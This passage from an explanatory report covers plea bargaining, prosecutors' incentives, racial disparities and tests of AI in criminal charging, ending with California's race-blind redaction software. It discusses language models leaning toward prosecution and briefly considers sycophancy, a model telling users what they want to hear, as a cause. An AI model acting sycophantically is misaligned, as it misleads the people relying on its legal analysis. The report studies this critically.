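These results only partly fit the shadow-of-trial model. The model predicts that nearly everyone would take the deal when the chance of losing is so high, yet 17 innocent students refused. Their innocence seems to have given them a reason to fight that the model leaves out. The threatened punishment also mattered less than the model predicts, although a sample of 76 could easily miss a moderate effect. *Plea-Bargaining Law* reports later experiments with similar accusations, in which changing the chance of conviction affected only innocent participants and changing the trial penalty had no significant effect.

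The 56 percent figure is not an estimate for real courts, because the students faced losing course credit rather than prison and had no lawyer. But the experiment shows why a guilty plea is imperfect evidence of guilt. If one in ten accused people were innocent and everyone pleaded guilty at the students' rates, about 7 percent of guilty pleas would be false. If half were innocent, the share would be 39 percent. Weak screening before an offer therefore makes guilty pleas less reliable, including as training data.

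### What happens when pleas count as wins

In *Prosecutor plea bargaining and conviction rate structure*, Ralston, Aimone and colleagues (2023) tested how a performance target changes bargaining. They asked 60 people, most of them undergraduates and 11 of them law students, to act as prosecutors in cases of petty theft. Later participants would have a chance to take up to $3 from one another, and the prosecutors knew their decisions could cost those people real money.

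Each prosecutor considered small, medium and large thefts with weak, medium or strong evidence. They could drop the case, go straight to trial or offer a plea. If they offered a plea, they also chose the heavier charge the defendant would face at trial after refusing. The prosecutors with the best conviction rates in their groups earned a bonus, which for undergraduates was $10 for first place and $7.50 for second. The conviction rate included guilty pleas for 32 prosecutors and only trials for the other 28.

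| | Pleas excluded | Pleas included |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the case | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| Went straight to trial | 50.7% | 32.5% |
| Offered a plea | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Average trial penalty, in steps on a six-step scale | 1.23 | 1.43 |

When pleas counted, prosecutors made many more offers and the trial penalty grew. Most of that growth came from harsher threats, whose severity rose from 3.14 to 3.58 on the six-step scale, though this increase was of borderline statistical significance. The terms they offered did not become milder, and the share of dropped cases barely changed.

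The experiment was small, and students competing for $10 are a rough substitute for career prosecutors. But the groups differed only in how the researchers calculated success, and that changed how the students bargained. A company that builds a plea tool has to make a similar choice when it decides what the software should maximise.

### Unequal bargains in Wisconsin

In *Criminalizing Race*, Berdejó (2018) followed Wisconsin cases from the first charge to the conviction to measure how much plea bargaining adds to racial gaps. The data covered 48,368 Dane County cases between 2000 and 2006, according to WitnessLA, a criminal justice news site. Prosecutors were 25 percent more likely to drop or reduce the main charge for white defendants than for Black defendants.

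The racial gap appeared in both felony and misdemeanour cases. White people who began with a felony charge were about 15 percent more likely to end up with a misdemeanour conviction, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Research Finds Evidence of Racial Bias in Plea Deals*. Among the 30,807 misdemeanour cases, white defendants were more than 74 percent more likely to end up with no charge that could have led to imprisonment, according to The Marshall Project's *When Race Tips the Scales in Plea Bargaining* (2017).

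Berdejó found the largest racial gaps in misdemeanours and minor felonies, and among people with no prior convictions. In severe felonies, and among people with prior convictions, Black and white defendants got similar results. He suggests that when prosecutors know little about someone, they may use race as a sign of whether that person will reoffend. That explanation fits the pattern, but court records can't prove it, especially since they rarely show which offers a defendant refused.

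Patterns may differ by place. In *Study's Data Show Racial Disparity in Plea Bargaining Outcomes*, Gilna reports on 907 felony cases handled by public defenders in a large Florida county. Black defendants were less likely to plead guilty, and the researchers expected them to get less in return if they did. If Black defendants there refused more offers because the offers were worse, a study of accepted pleas alone would understate the inequality.

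### Inside Philadelphia's plea offers

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, got unusual access to the Philadelphia district attorney's office for *An Exploration of Prosecutorial Discretion in Plea Bargaining in Philadelphia* (Matei, Robin and colleagues, 2022). The researchers analysed 26,513 cases that ended in a guilty outcome between 2018 and 2021, read 115 files from negotiated pleas, and surveyed 65 of the office's 225 prosecutors. They also interviewed 11 prosecutors, nine people who worked in criminal defence and five people who had accepted pleas.

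Even with this access, the researchers couldn't reconstruct most negotiations because the office did not systematically record its offers. In files that contained more than one offer, the terms mostly became more lenient over time. A defendant who took the first offer might therefore have done better by waiting, but waiting would be harder in jail.

In one study, people held in jail before trial generally got worse plea outcomes, and Black defendants got longer sentences and more time in custody than white defendants. The study can't show how much of either gap came from bargaining, because detained people may have faced more serious cases, and the Black defendants in the sample had more severe charges and longer records on average.

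Nearly half of the surveyed prosecutors thought that innocent people "sometimes" or "often" accept guilty pleas. Only 29 percent of the office answered the survey, so the figure may not represent the whole office. Some people who had accepted pleas said they were innocent but had wanted to get out of jail or to know for certain what would happen to them. Defence lawyers also considered which judge had the case, because some judges had a reputation for punishing people who lost at trial.

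Matei and colleagues recommend that courts cap trial sentences relative to the most lenient plea offer. Under the shadow-of-trial model, if a judge could impose no more than one and a half times the best offer, a plea would make sense only for a defendant whose chance of conviction was above 67 percent. The innocent woman with a 20 percent chance of conviction would do better at trial. Prosecutors might respond by making less generous offers, which would hurt guilty defendants who now benefit from large discounts.

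### What software could reveal

Philadelphia lacks a record of charges and plea offers. A tool that logged them could reveal charge stacking. Suppose an office adds a gun count in 200 cases, of which 195 end in a plea and five go to trial. It drops the count in 190 of the plea cases and keeps it in all five trials. A supervisor could then ask whether prosecutors were adding the count to win a conviction on it or to get defendants to plead.

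The same log could show unequal offers. Berdejó's results are good evidence that offices need to compare their offers, but it is only an inference that software would lead them to do so. An office could record its offers in a simple database today, without AI.

### Finding the harshest threat

Software trained on a record of accepted and refused offers would also learn to predict what people will accept. If an office told such a tool to get the longest sentence it could without a trial, the tool could compare charging the innocent woman with a crime that carries ten years and one that carries 25. In the model, the longest plea sentence she would accept is two years under the lighter charge and five under the heavier one. The tool would therefore recommend the heavier charge and an offer just under five years, even if nobody had told it to use the heavier charge as a threat.

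American law would often allow this, as it allowed the threat of a life sentence in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*. Ralston and colleagues saw threats grow once pleas counted as wins, which is some evidence that people bargain this way when a target rewards it.

The remaining steps are inference. A tool would need enough data to predict who will accept an offer, and many offices don't have it. Harsher threats would also have to work, and the cheating experiments found no clear sign that they did. But those experiments compared mild punishments, and the difference between 10 and 25 years in prison might have a much larger effect.

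If the predictions did work, they would probably rely on facts unrelated to guilt. Jail before trial makes people more likely to plead guilty, so a tool could learn to recommend harsher offers for people who can't afford bail. Risk scores, which already influence some pleas in Virginia, could be used the same way if they predicted who would accept a harsh offer. An office could reduce the danger by settling the charges before the tool estimates a plea and by keeping detention status out of the estimate. The choice of goal matters more, because if the software were designed to propose the lowest sentence consistent with the office's policy, a bigger threat would not serve that goal.

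### A better forecast for one side

An accurate forecast of a trial's outcome would be most useful to one side if the other side didn't have it. Suppose a man faces ten years in prison and has a 30 percent chance of conviction, but has seen little of the evidence and thinks the chance is 60 percent. He would accept a plea deal of up to six years. A prosecutor with a good forecast would know that his expected sentence at trial is only three years, and could offer five. The man would take the deal believing it was a year shorter than his expected sentence, though it was two years longer.

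If the defendant saw the same forecast, he could refuse any offer above three years. This is the strongest argument for AI in plea bargaining, because shared forecasts would reduce the uncertainty that Bellin considers the central problem. Innocent people might benefit most because, as Bibas points out, someone who wasn't at the scene doesn't know what the evidence contains and finds it harder to tell when a prosecutor is bluffing.

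But a shared forecast could also push innocent people to plead guilty. In the later cheating experiments, only the innocent students' choices changed with the chance of conviction. An official forecast that overstates that chance might therefore do the most harm to innocent suspects. This is an inference from student experiments, but it is relevant wherever officials show AI forecasts to suspects, as they do in Shanghai.

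The forecasts may also be inaccurate. A model can learn about verdicts only from cases that went to trial, which are a small and unusual group. If Bibas is right that prosecutors try their strongest cases and bargain away the weak ones, the training data would include few weak cases. The model might then overestimate the chance of conviction in those cases, where defendants most need a good estimate.

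### The caseload limit

Prosecutors drop many cases, or offer lenient deals, because they don't have time to pursue them all. If software did much of the work, that limit would matter less. Suppose an office receives 1,300 cases a year but has time for only 1,000, and drops the 300 with the weakest evidence. A tool that cut the work on each case by a quarter would let the same staff pursue all 1,300. Prosecutors would rarely win the added cases at trial, but they could offer short sentences or probation, and many defendants would accept to avoid the risk of a trial.

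Several findings support the link between workload and leniency. Bibas cites a study of federal drug cases in which busier offices obtained shorter sentences, and its researchers concluded that heavy caseloads lead prosecutors to offer better deals. Pfaff's data also support the link because felony cases per arrest rose as the number of prosecutors grew. In the Judicature discussion, Erin Blondel, a former federal prosecutor, said that about a quarter of felonies nationwide end in dismissal. These figures don't show how many cases prosecutors dropped for lack of time, and some dismissals surely result from missing witnesses or mercy.

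We can only infer that AI would save prosecutors' offices enough time to change this, and that they would use the time to pursue weak cases. They could instead use it to read files more carefully on the first day and drop bad arrests sooner. Courts and public defenders would still have limited capacity, although a quick plea takes up little of it. Defence lawyers with similar tools could also investigate more cases and threaten to take more of them to trial.

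Time pressure is a poor way to protect people from weak charges, since it also leads overworked defence lawyers to recommend pleas in cases they haven't examined. But an office that removed it would need another safeguard. Matei and colleagues suggest that prosecutors consider withdrawing a case before they make a particularly low offer. Software could apply that rule by sending a file to a supervisor whenever the proposed sentence was less than a tenth of the likely trial sentence. An offer of six months against a possible ten years would qualify, and the supervisor would have to decide whether the innocent woman's case should continue.

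## Tests of language models on police reports

Researchers can run vignette experiments on language models as well as on prosecutors. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which makes small differences easier to detect than with the few hundred prosecutors who judged the case of the man at the train station.

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, ran the most direct test of charging so far. They asked ChatGPT for more than 140,000 legal memos about real arrests and expected the memos to show racial bias. They found no clear sign of it but did find a *default toward prosecution*, a model's tendency to recommend charges even when the file gives good reason not to.

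### Twenty arrests and 140,000 memos

The memos concerned 20 arrests in Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City for shoplifting, drug possession or possession with intent to sell. The researchers obtained the police reports through public records requests and made 30 copies of each. Half the copies gave the suspect a name common among Black men, and the other half a name common among white men. Every copy also stated his race, as real reports usually do.

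They then wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw added. Eight reports got a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency that left the main evidence intact. Four got a moderate flaw, which made prosecution harder but not impossible. The other eight got a severe flaw, a problem with the evidence or police conduct that undermined the whole case.

The model received each report with four different prompts. In the short prosecutor prompt, the user was a prosecutor who needed a memo on whether to file charges or dismiss the case. In the long version, the prosecutor asked for a detailed legal analysis and a choice between filing charges and diversion, and told the model to consider caseloads and limited resources. In the other two prompts, one short and one long, the user was a defence lawyer who wanted to know how the prosecutor would probably proceed.

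Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers submitted each combination of report, name, version and prompt 30 times. With 20 reports, 30 names, two versions and four prompts, this produced 144,000 memos. Each memo came with a score for how strongly it favoured charges. The results use a 100-point scale with a filing threshold of 50, where higher scores favour charges and lower ones favour dismissal or diversion.

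### What the scores showed

White suspects scored about half a point higher than Black suspects, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the experiment could detect a gap of roughly 1 to 2.5 points, so race probably had no large average effect in these 20 cases.

Scores were high for nearly everyone. They averaged 68.5 for a high school student caught with a marijuana vape and 70.9 for a person accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods. Many American prosecutors would divert or drop both cases.

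Planted flaws lowered the scores, but only severe ones lowered them much. Under the long defence prompt, a minor flaw took off about 4 points, a moderate one about 6 and a severe one about 35. These figures come from a regression, a statistical method that starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts points for each feature of the report and the prompt. The baseline of 73.86 is for the long defence prompt and a report with no planted flaw. For a severe flaw under the short prosecutor prompt, the calculation is:

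73.86 (baseline) + 10.65 (short prompt) + 6.62 (prosecutor prompt) − 3.27 (short prosecutor prompt) − 35.23 (severe flaw) + 20.22 (severe flaw, short prompt) + 3.49 (severe flaw, prosecutor prompt) − 16.14 (all three together) ≈ 60

The same method gives the other scores in this table.

| Predicted score | No planted flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prosecutor prompt | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
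| Short defence prompt | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Long prosecutor prompt | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Long defence prompt | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

The exact scores are uncertain because the baseline depends on how the regression handled average differences between the 20 reports. Another choice would shift every score in the table by the same amount. Pulvino and colleagues describe the prediction of 60 as hovering near the threshold. The gaps between scores are more reliable, and they show that the prompt mattered a great deal. When the flaw was severe, a prosecutor who typed a quick request would typically get a recommendation to charge, while one who wrote detailed instructions would get a score close to even.

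Some of the memos are alarming. In one report, the police had stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched the person and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs as evidence, leaving almost no case. The model didn't mention this and recommended prosecution because of the seriousness of the offence. In another case, a memo for a defence lawyer noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine, but still predicted that the prosecutor would file charges.

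The model's memos that mentioned a legal issue had an average score of 45, but 36 percent of them still recommended prosecution. The model did better with the most obvious errors, such as a report stating that the police had arrested the wrong people.

### Weak points in the experiment

High scores alone don't show that the model was harsher than people, because the researchers didn't give the reports to any prosecutors. Almost every prosecutor in the train station survey also chose to charge, so the model may have reproduced a common human habit. To find out, researchers would have to give prosecutors the same flawed reports and count how many noticed the flaws.

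The small drops for minor and moderate flaws are also less worrying than they look. The researchers defined a minor flaw as one that did not significantly undermine the evidence, and a moderate flaw as one that left prosecution possible, so a careful lawyer might take only a few points off for either. Severe flaws are a fairer test, and with the long prosecutor prompt, the average for those cases fell to about the threshold. That is still a poor result for cases that should mostly end in dismissal, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the article's claim that the model systematically recommends prosecution even when files show clear constitutional violations.

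The short prosecutor prompt didn't offer diversion, a likely outcome for many of these arrests. It also had the model score "the certainty of our recommendation" from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that the prosecutor should certainly file the case. A model could have misinterpreted this and given a high score to indicate certainty that the case should be dismissed. The prompt didn't specify a threshold, so it is unclear whether the model used 5 as the dividing line.

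The defence prompts asked the model to forecast the prosecutor's decision, not to argue for the client. If prosecutors usually charge such cases, a high score was the right answer. This weakens the claim that the default persisted when the model worked for the defence.

The researchers counted legal issues by searching the memos for keywords, including "unconstitutional", "tested negative", "footage", "accused" and "weak". A memo would count as raising a legal issue if it called the suspect "the accused", but might not if it said a judge would suppress the evidence because the police had no warrant. The long defence prompt also asked for a section on the strengths and weaknesses of the case, so if the search matched parts of words, "weak" would have flagged almost every memo with that heading. This problem affects the 36 percent figure but not the scores in the table.

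The study's most obvious limitation is that it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced with far more capable models. Pulvino and colleagues reply that newer models probably reason better about law but will have their own leanings, which no one will see without testing for them. They compare the old model to a low-resolution camera that could make out a crime scene but not the racial signal in a name. A more capable model might stop defaulting to prosecution and become more sensitive to race.

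That is a good reason to test every model before an office relies on it, especially since companies already sell drafting tools built on general-purpose models. It isn't evidence that current models share the same default. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model, so the evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 comes from related tasks.

### Why a model might lean toward charging

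Pulvino and colleagues' main explanation is that models learn from text, and prosecutors' dropped cases leave very little of it. A charge can produce a court filing, a press release, several news stories and a record of the guilty plea, while a decision not to prosecute may leave only a line in an office database.

An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the public text could be. Suppose prosecutors charge 70 of 100 arrested people and decline or divert the other 30. Each charged case produces five public documents, while three of the other cases produce one each and the rest produce none. A model trained on all of this text would learn from 350 documents about charged cases and three about the others. The declined and diverted cases would make up 30 percent of the arrests but less than 1 percent of the documents.

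The available documents also tend to favour the prosecution. Charging papers state accusations as facts, and press releases and many crime stories start from the police account. Defence lawyers usually avoid drawing attention to their clients. Because so few cases go to trial, there are few records in which someone disputes the prosecutor's version. Older text may also reflect the harsher politics of decades when candidates competed to be tough on crime.

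This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it varied the prompts and reports but not the training data. The police report could also explain part of the default, since an officer writes it partly to justify an arrest. The wording of the request also mattered. On reports without a planted flaw, short prompts raised scores by 7 to 11 points over long ones, with no change in training.

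Another possible cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If this were the main cause, switching the user from a prosecutor to a defence lawyer should have lowered the scores sharply, but on unflawed reports it lowered them by only 3 to 7 points. However, the defence lawyer had asked for a prediction, so even a very sycophantic model would probably have given much the same answer.

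### Whether newer models catch unlawful stops

If models lack examples of weak cases, training them on such examples should help. *Prose and Cons*, a draft paper by Abrams and Choi on police stops of pedestrians in a large American city, provides some evidence that it does. Police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone. Lawyers for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit had read officers' written explanations for 41,332 stops and judged about 20 percent unlawful. For one stop they judged unlawful, the officer wrote little more than that a man was acting suspiciously in front of a high school.

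Abrams and Choi gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, a detailed explanation of the law and asked it to judge stops from the same set. They also *fine-tuned* an older model, GPT-4.1, by training it further on thousands of the lawyers' decisions. A law student judged stops as well, after several rounds of feedback. In the table, the lawyers' judgments count as correct.

| | Accuracy | Unlawful stops caught | Lawful stops wrongly flagged |
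|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every stop lawful | 80.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Law student | 77.0% | about 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | about 45% | about 10% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 90.1% | about 70% | about 5% |

In every row but the top one, the last two columns are estimates based on the reported accuracy and F1 score, a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms. The estimates hold if the tested stops included the same share of lawful stops as the full set.

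GPT-5.2 was barely more accurate than a rule that called every stop lawful, and it missed about half of the unlawful ones. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method that counted words in the officers' explanations, was 83.4 percent accurate after training on the lawyers' decisions, so relevant examples evidently mattered more than general ability.

Many real stops are borderline, which made this test harder than one with planted flaws. When lawyers for the city and the plaintiffs judged the same 1,311 stops, they agreed on only 87 percent. GPT-5.2 might do much better with an obvious violation, such as the search of the person handing out flyers. But the test was also easier in one way, because the model had only one legal question to answer. A model that drafts a charging memo has to raise the problem without being prompted, while also describing the offence and choosing the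 charges.

The fine-tuned model could be useful to prosecutors as a check on the police. On the 85 percent of stops where it was most confident, its answers matched the lawyers' 95 percent of the time. It was less confident about stops on which the two sides' lawyers tended to disagree, so an office could have a person review those. But the model uses only the officer's written account, so it would accept a good reason that the officer invented. A prosecutor might catch the lie on the body-camera video.

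### Mercy and severity

There is less evidence on mercy, and it comes from tests of models acting as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Changing the prompt didn't make it behave more like the judges.

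This may be a virtue in an appeal, since sympathy for a defendant doesn't strengthen his legal argument. But in a charging decision, a suspect's circumstances can be a legitimate reason to let him go. A model that considered only the legal rule would miss much of what mattered about Adam Foss's young computer thief. A charging prompt could tell the model to consider such circumstances, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

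*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences proposed by language models with the real ones in Chinese criminal cases. The proposals were off by an average of more than five years, and by an average of 219 percent of the real sentence. A proposal that is too short can be off by at most 100 percent, so many of the proposals must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. The study is good evidence that a model can be much harsher than a country's courts, but it provides little evidence about the strongest models available now.

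A model can also choose too severe a charge, which the scores from the 20 arrests don't measure. In the Albuquerque shooting that Andrews and McCants discuss, the real prosecutor chose aggravated assault on a peace officer over attempted murder. Attempted first-degree murder in New Mexico requires proof of deliberate intent to kill, and the defence could have argued that the shots were warnings or that the noise was fireworks. Assault carried a comparable sentence and was easier to prove. If a model recommended attempted murder and the prosecutor recommended assault, a test that scored only the decision to file charges would count them as in full agreement.

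### Consistency and the order of evidence

A charging tool should give the same answer whatever order the facts arrive in. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's probable guilt from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

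People gave ratings 0.8 points higher on average when the incriminating passage came last. The difference was 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for GPT-5.2. In half the trials, the people and models also gave a rating after the first passage. This increased the effect of order on the final rating to 1.8 points for people, 1.8 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-5.2.

The newer model was therefore steadier than both the older one and people, though not completely neutral. The extra rating is relevant to prosecutors because an office might ask a model to screen a case when it arrives and again when more evidence comes in. The researchers also told the models to act as legal experts, think carefully or be ready to justify their answers, but none of these instructions reliably removed the effect. The models could reply only with a number, however, and might have been more consistent if they had written out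 their reasoning first.

Models compare best with people on consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

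The result is stronger evidence for consistency than for accuracy. A program that always printed the judges' average sentence would beat nearly every judge on this measure without reading the case. The average may also be wrong if the judges share a bias. For charging, a fairer test would include cases that most prosecutors handle badly, such as arrests that look routine but rest on an unlawful search.

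### Race in newer models

The half-point gap in the 20 arrests doesn't show whether newer models treat defendants equally. Hu and colleagues made 177,100 altered versions of the facts in Chinese court judgments, changing details such as the defendant's sex, wealth or ethnicity that should not have affected the sentence. They tested 16 models, and 14 of the 15 run at a setting meant to minimise randomness showed statistically significant differences more often than chance would explain. Models that treated men and women differently were generally more lenient toward women, and those influenced by a defendant's registered residence tended to be harsher toward people from rural areas. The defendant's wealth had a statistically significant effect in 10 of 13 models.

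Newer models in the study were no fairer than older ones. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately were more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing habits. These counts measure how often a difference was too large to be due to chance, not how many months it added to a sentence. The findings may not apply to American racial categories or to charging.

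*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on a task closer to policing, judging how urgently police should respond to a call. It compared calls that described the suspect as a Black man with the same calls without any mention of race. In three of the five scenarios, including a stabbing in a park and a bicycle theft, mentioning race made no overall difference. When the caller reported a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, the English-language calls that mentioned a Black man were rated slightly more urgent. When the caller was being followed home at night, mentioning a Black man made the ratings less urgent. An average across all five scenarios could hide both effects.

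## Race-blind charging in California

In California, AI software removes signs of race from police reports before a prosecutor first decides whether to bring charges, but it doesn't recommend what to decide. This practice, called *race-blind charging*, is the clearest large-scale example of AI changing what a prosecutor sees while leaving the choice to her.

Carolyn Palumbo, a prosecutor in Yolo County, near Sacramento, described one of these files at a press conference covered in Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021). Police suspected two people of shoplifting from a market. Palumbo knew the market was in Davis, but not exactly where. The report called one suspect "defendant 1" and gave no name, race or sex.

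### Two decisions on each case

California's legislature passed the race-blind charging law unanimously in 2022, and it took effect for prosecutors in January 2025. Under section 741 of the state's Penal Code, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, a prosecutor first reads a redacted file and decides only whether to charge the case at all. She then reads the full file and any other evidence, makes the final decision and chooses the charges.

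The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require the same prosecutor to make both decisions. Offices must hide the names, stated race or ethnicity, and skin colour of suspects, victims and witnesses, and may also hide indirect clues to race.

If the prosecutor changes her mind between the two stages, she must record and explain the change. Offices can offer a list of standard explanations, such as a video that revealed a legal defence or a suspect who qualified for diversion. Anyone can request the explanation, but only after the defendant is sentenced or the case is dismissed, so a defendant can't use it while negotiating a plea.

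Offices can exclude many kinds of cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and gang crimes. They can also exclude physical confrontations caught on video, such as the struggle between the man with the jacket and the guard.

Even when a case goes through race-blind review, the law misses an important part of the decision, which is how serious the charge is. A prosecutor might read the redacted file and decide to charge a suspect, with a minor theft in mind, then charge him with robbery after learning his race. She wouldn't have to explain the change, because both decisions were to charge. California's record of changed decisions would therefore not reveal a racial gap in the severity of charges, like the one Rehavi and Starr found in federal cases.

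### How the software works

The Computational Policy Lab, a university research group, built its first redaction program, bc1, in 2019. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) explains that bc1 used search rules, lists of local street names, and software that recognises people's names. The rules had to remove "Black" from "Black male" but leave "black car" alone. Developers also had to adapt bc1 to each place, which wasn't practical for California's roughly 600 law enforcement agencies.

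Its successor, bc2, uses a large language model and needs no local lists. Walia and colleagues, who helped develop it, describe these steps:

1. The prosecutor's office sends in a police report, often as a scan. A Microsoft computer vision program turns the pages into text.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, finds the narrative, the part where officers describe what happened, and leaves out the surrounding forms.
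3. In a second request, GPT-4.1 replaces names, mentions of race, locations, and physical descriptions such as hairstyle and eye colour with labels. Each person keeps the same label throughout, so the prosecutor can still tell who hit whom.
4. The program compares the new text with the original. By default, it rejects the redaction and tries again if changes other than the labels exceed about 10 percent of the text.
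5. The narrative goes to the office's case management system, where the prosecutor reads it and records her first decision.

The fourth step can catch a model that rewrites or invents large parts of a report. It could still miss a dropped "not", which might change the case completely. The prosecutor can correct such an error at the second stage, but only if she reads the original carefully.

The state doesn't require offices to hide locations, but the lab added them because a neighbourhood can be a strong clue to race. Los Angeles County goes further. *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*, an office memo by the county's chief deputy district attorney (Katz, 2025), includes the language a person speaks and the names of gangs in its list of details to hide.

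### How many cases go through it

Walia and colleagues sent public records requests to all 58 California counties in early 2025. Twenty-nine reported using bc2, 17 used other systems, five said they weren't complying and seven didn't answer. Thirteen of the 17 bought closed-source products from two companies, and the other four built their own. A county could count as participating even if it covered few cases. The San Bernardino County District Attorney's Office, for example, began with one police agency's cases involving suspects who were not in custody.

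San Francisco was one of the five that weren't complying. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that the city's district attorney said she needed about $1.4 million for software and about seven new staff. Offices that use the lab's software get it free, but they told the lab that blind review adds roughly 20 percent to the time spent on a case. In August 2026 a state commission unanimously approved a claim by local governments for these costs, according to RCRC (2026), an association of rural counties. Any payment still depends on further steps, including a statewide cost estimate, according to the Commission on State Mandates' *Draft Expedited Parameters and Guidelines*.

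Seventeen offices that supplied figures completed 119,030 blind reviews in 2025, about 73 percent of the 164,058 cases they had referred for blind review. Los Angeles accounted for nearly half of the completed reviews, but it finished only 63 percent of those it started and gave no breakdown of what went wrong with the rest.

The other 16 offices did give reasons. In about 8,000 cases, prosecutors said they couldn't carry out a blind review, and in nearly half of these they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Redaction software can't fix that problem, which is probably worst in small offices and in cases involving people whom police arrest often.

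Prosecutors reported that bc2 had missed race-related information in 1,138 cases. Walia and colleagues put the rate at 0.7 percent, but that figure works out only if the total includes the Los Angeles cases, for which there is no breakdown of failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6 percent. Prosecutors may also overlook some mistakes or not report them.

### How completely bc2 removes the required details

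To check the software independently of prosecutors' reports, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. They tested redaction on 1,067 of these, chosen because they had long narratives and no earlier redactions. A more capable OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, searched each redacted narrative for anything bc2 had missed. A person also checked a sample of 103 documents, and the researchers used the results to correct for the model's errors.

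In 96.7 percent of narratives, the latest version of bc2 removed every detail that the state requires to be removed. This is a strict standard, since one missed name in a 10,000-word report counts as a failure. When the researchers also counted locations and the other details that bc2 tries to hide, the success rate was 93.3 percent. Some of the failures were borderline, such as a mention of an interstate highway.

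The first version of bc2 failed on 30 percent of narratives by the broader standard. It sometimes missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male, as well as foreign-language text that hinted at someone's ethnicity. The researchers rewrote the instructions after finding these problems in testing, but they measured the improvement on the same reports, so bc2 might do somewhat worse on new ones. The offices' 2025 cases may have gone through earlier, less reliable versions.

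### Whether a reader can still guess someone's race

Even when every required detail is redacted, a person's way of speaking, clothes, car or alleged crime can suggest their race. Walia and colleagues therefore tested how well a computer could predict race from the remaining information.

The researchers gave 1,445 police reports to Grok 4.3, a language model from xAI. The model scored how strongly each type of clue suggested that the arrested person was not white, and a statistical model combined the scores into a prediction. To imitate redaction, they withheld the scores for clues that the state rule or bc2 would hide. The results therefore show how well redaction would work if it never missed anything it was meant to hide, such as a name.

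They scored the predictions using *AUC*. Suppose a computer reads two reports from the same county, one about a white person and one about someone who isn't white. The AUC is the chance that it correctly picks which is which. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Information available | AUC | Share of removable signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted report | 0.821 | 100% |
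| What remains under the state rule | 0.702 | 59% |
| What remains under bc2 | 0.627 | 34% |
| Only basic facts such as the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0% |

The last row is a practical floor, because a prosecutor has to know what crime she is considering. Under the state rule, the score is 0.173 above that floor. Because bc2 also hides locations and more physical details, it lowers the score by a further 0.075:

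(0.702 − 0.627) ÷ (0.702 − 0.529) = 0.075 ÷ 0.173 ≈ 43%

bc2 removes about 43 percent of the racial signal that the state rule leaves. The estimate is rough, since the margins of error around 0.702 and 0.627 overlap slightly. Walia and colleagues recommend that California require offices to hide locations too.

About a third of the removable signal remains even after redaction by bc2. This is hard to reconcile with the Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* page, which says that redaction comes "close to the theoretical limit". Results for bc1 partly support that claim. In the 2021 study, a researcher who read the redacted reports scored between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a computer that knew only the alleged crime. But a computer with the redacted reports scored 0.75. An experienced prosecutor might do better or worse than either, and nobody has published a test of how well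 prosecutors guess.

### Charging decisions in the first pilot

Hiding race can change charging decisions only if race was affecting them. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues examined six years of decisions at the office that first used bc1. After adjusting for the alleged crime, recent arrests and other factors, they found no statistically significant difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and white suspects. They don't name the office, but the dates match the San Francisco pilot that Poggio describes.

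Prosecutors there completed more than 400 blind reviews between late 2019 and early 2020. They eventually charged 57 percent of these cases, compared with 52 percent of cases without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. The pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. It also wasn't a proper randomised trial, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

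Yolo County later found no statistically significant racial difference in its charging either. Neither result shows whether blinding would help in an office where prosecutors do discriminate.

### The randomised trial

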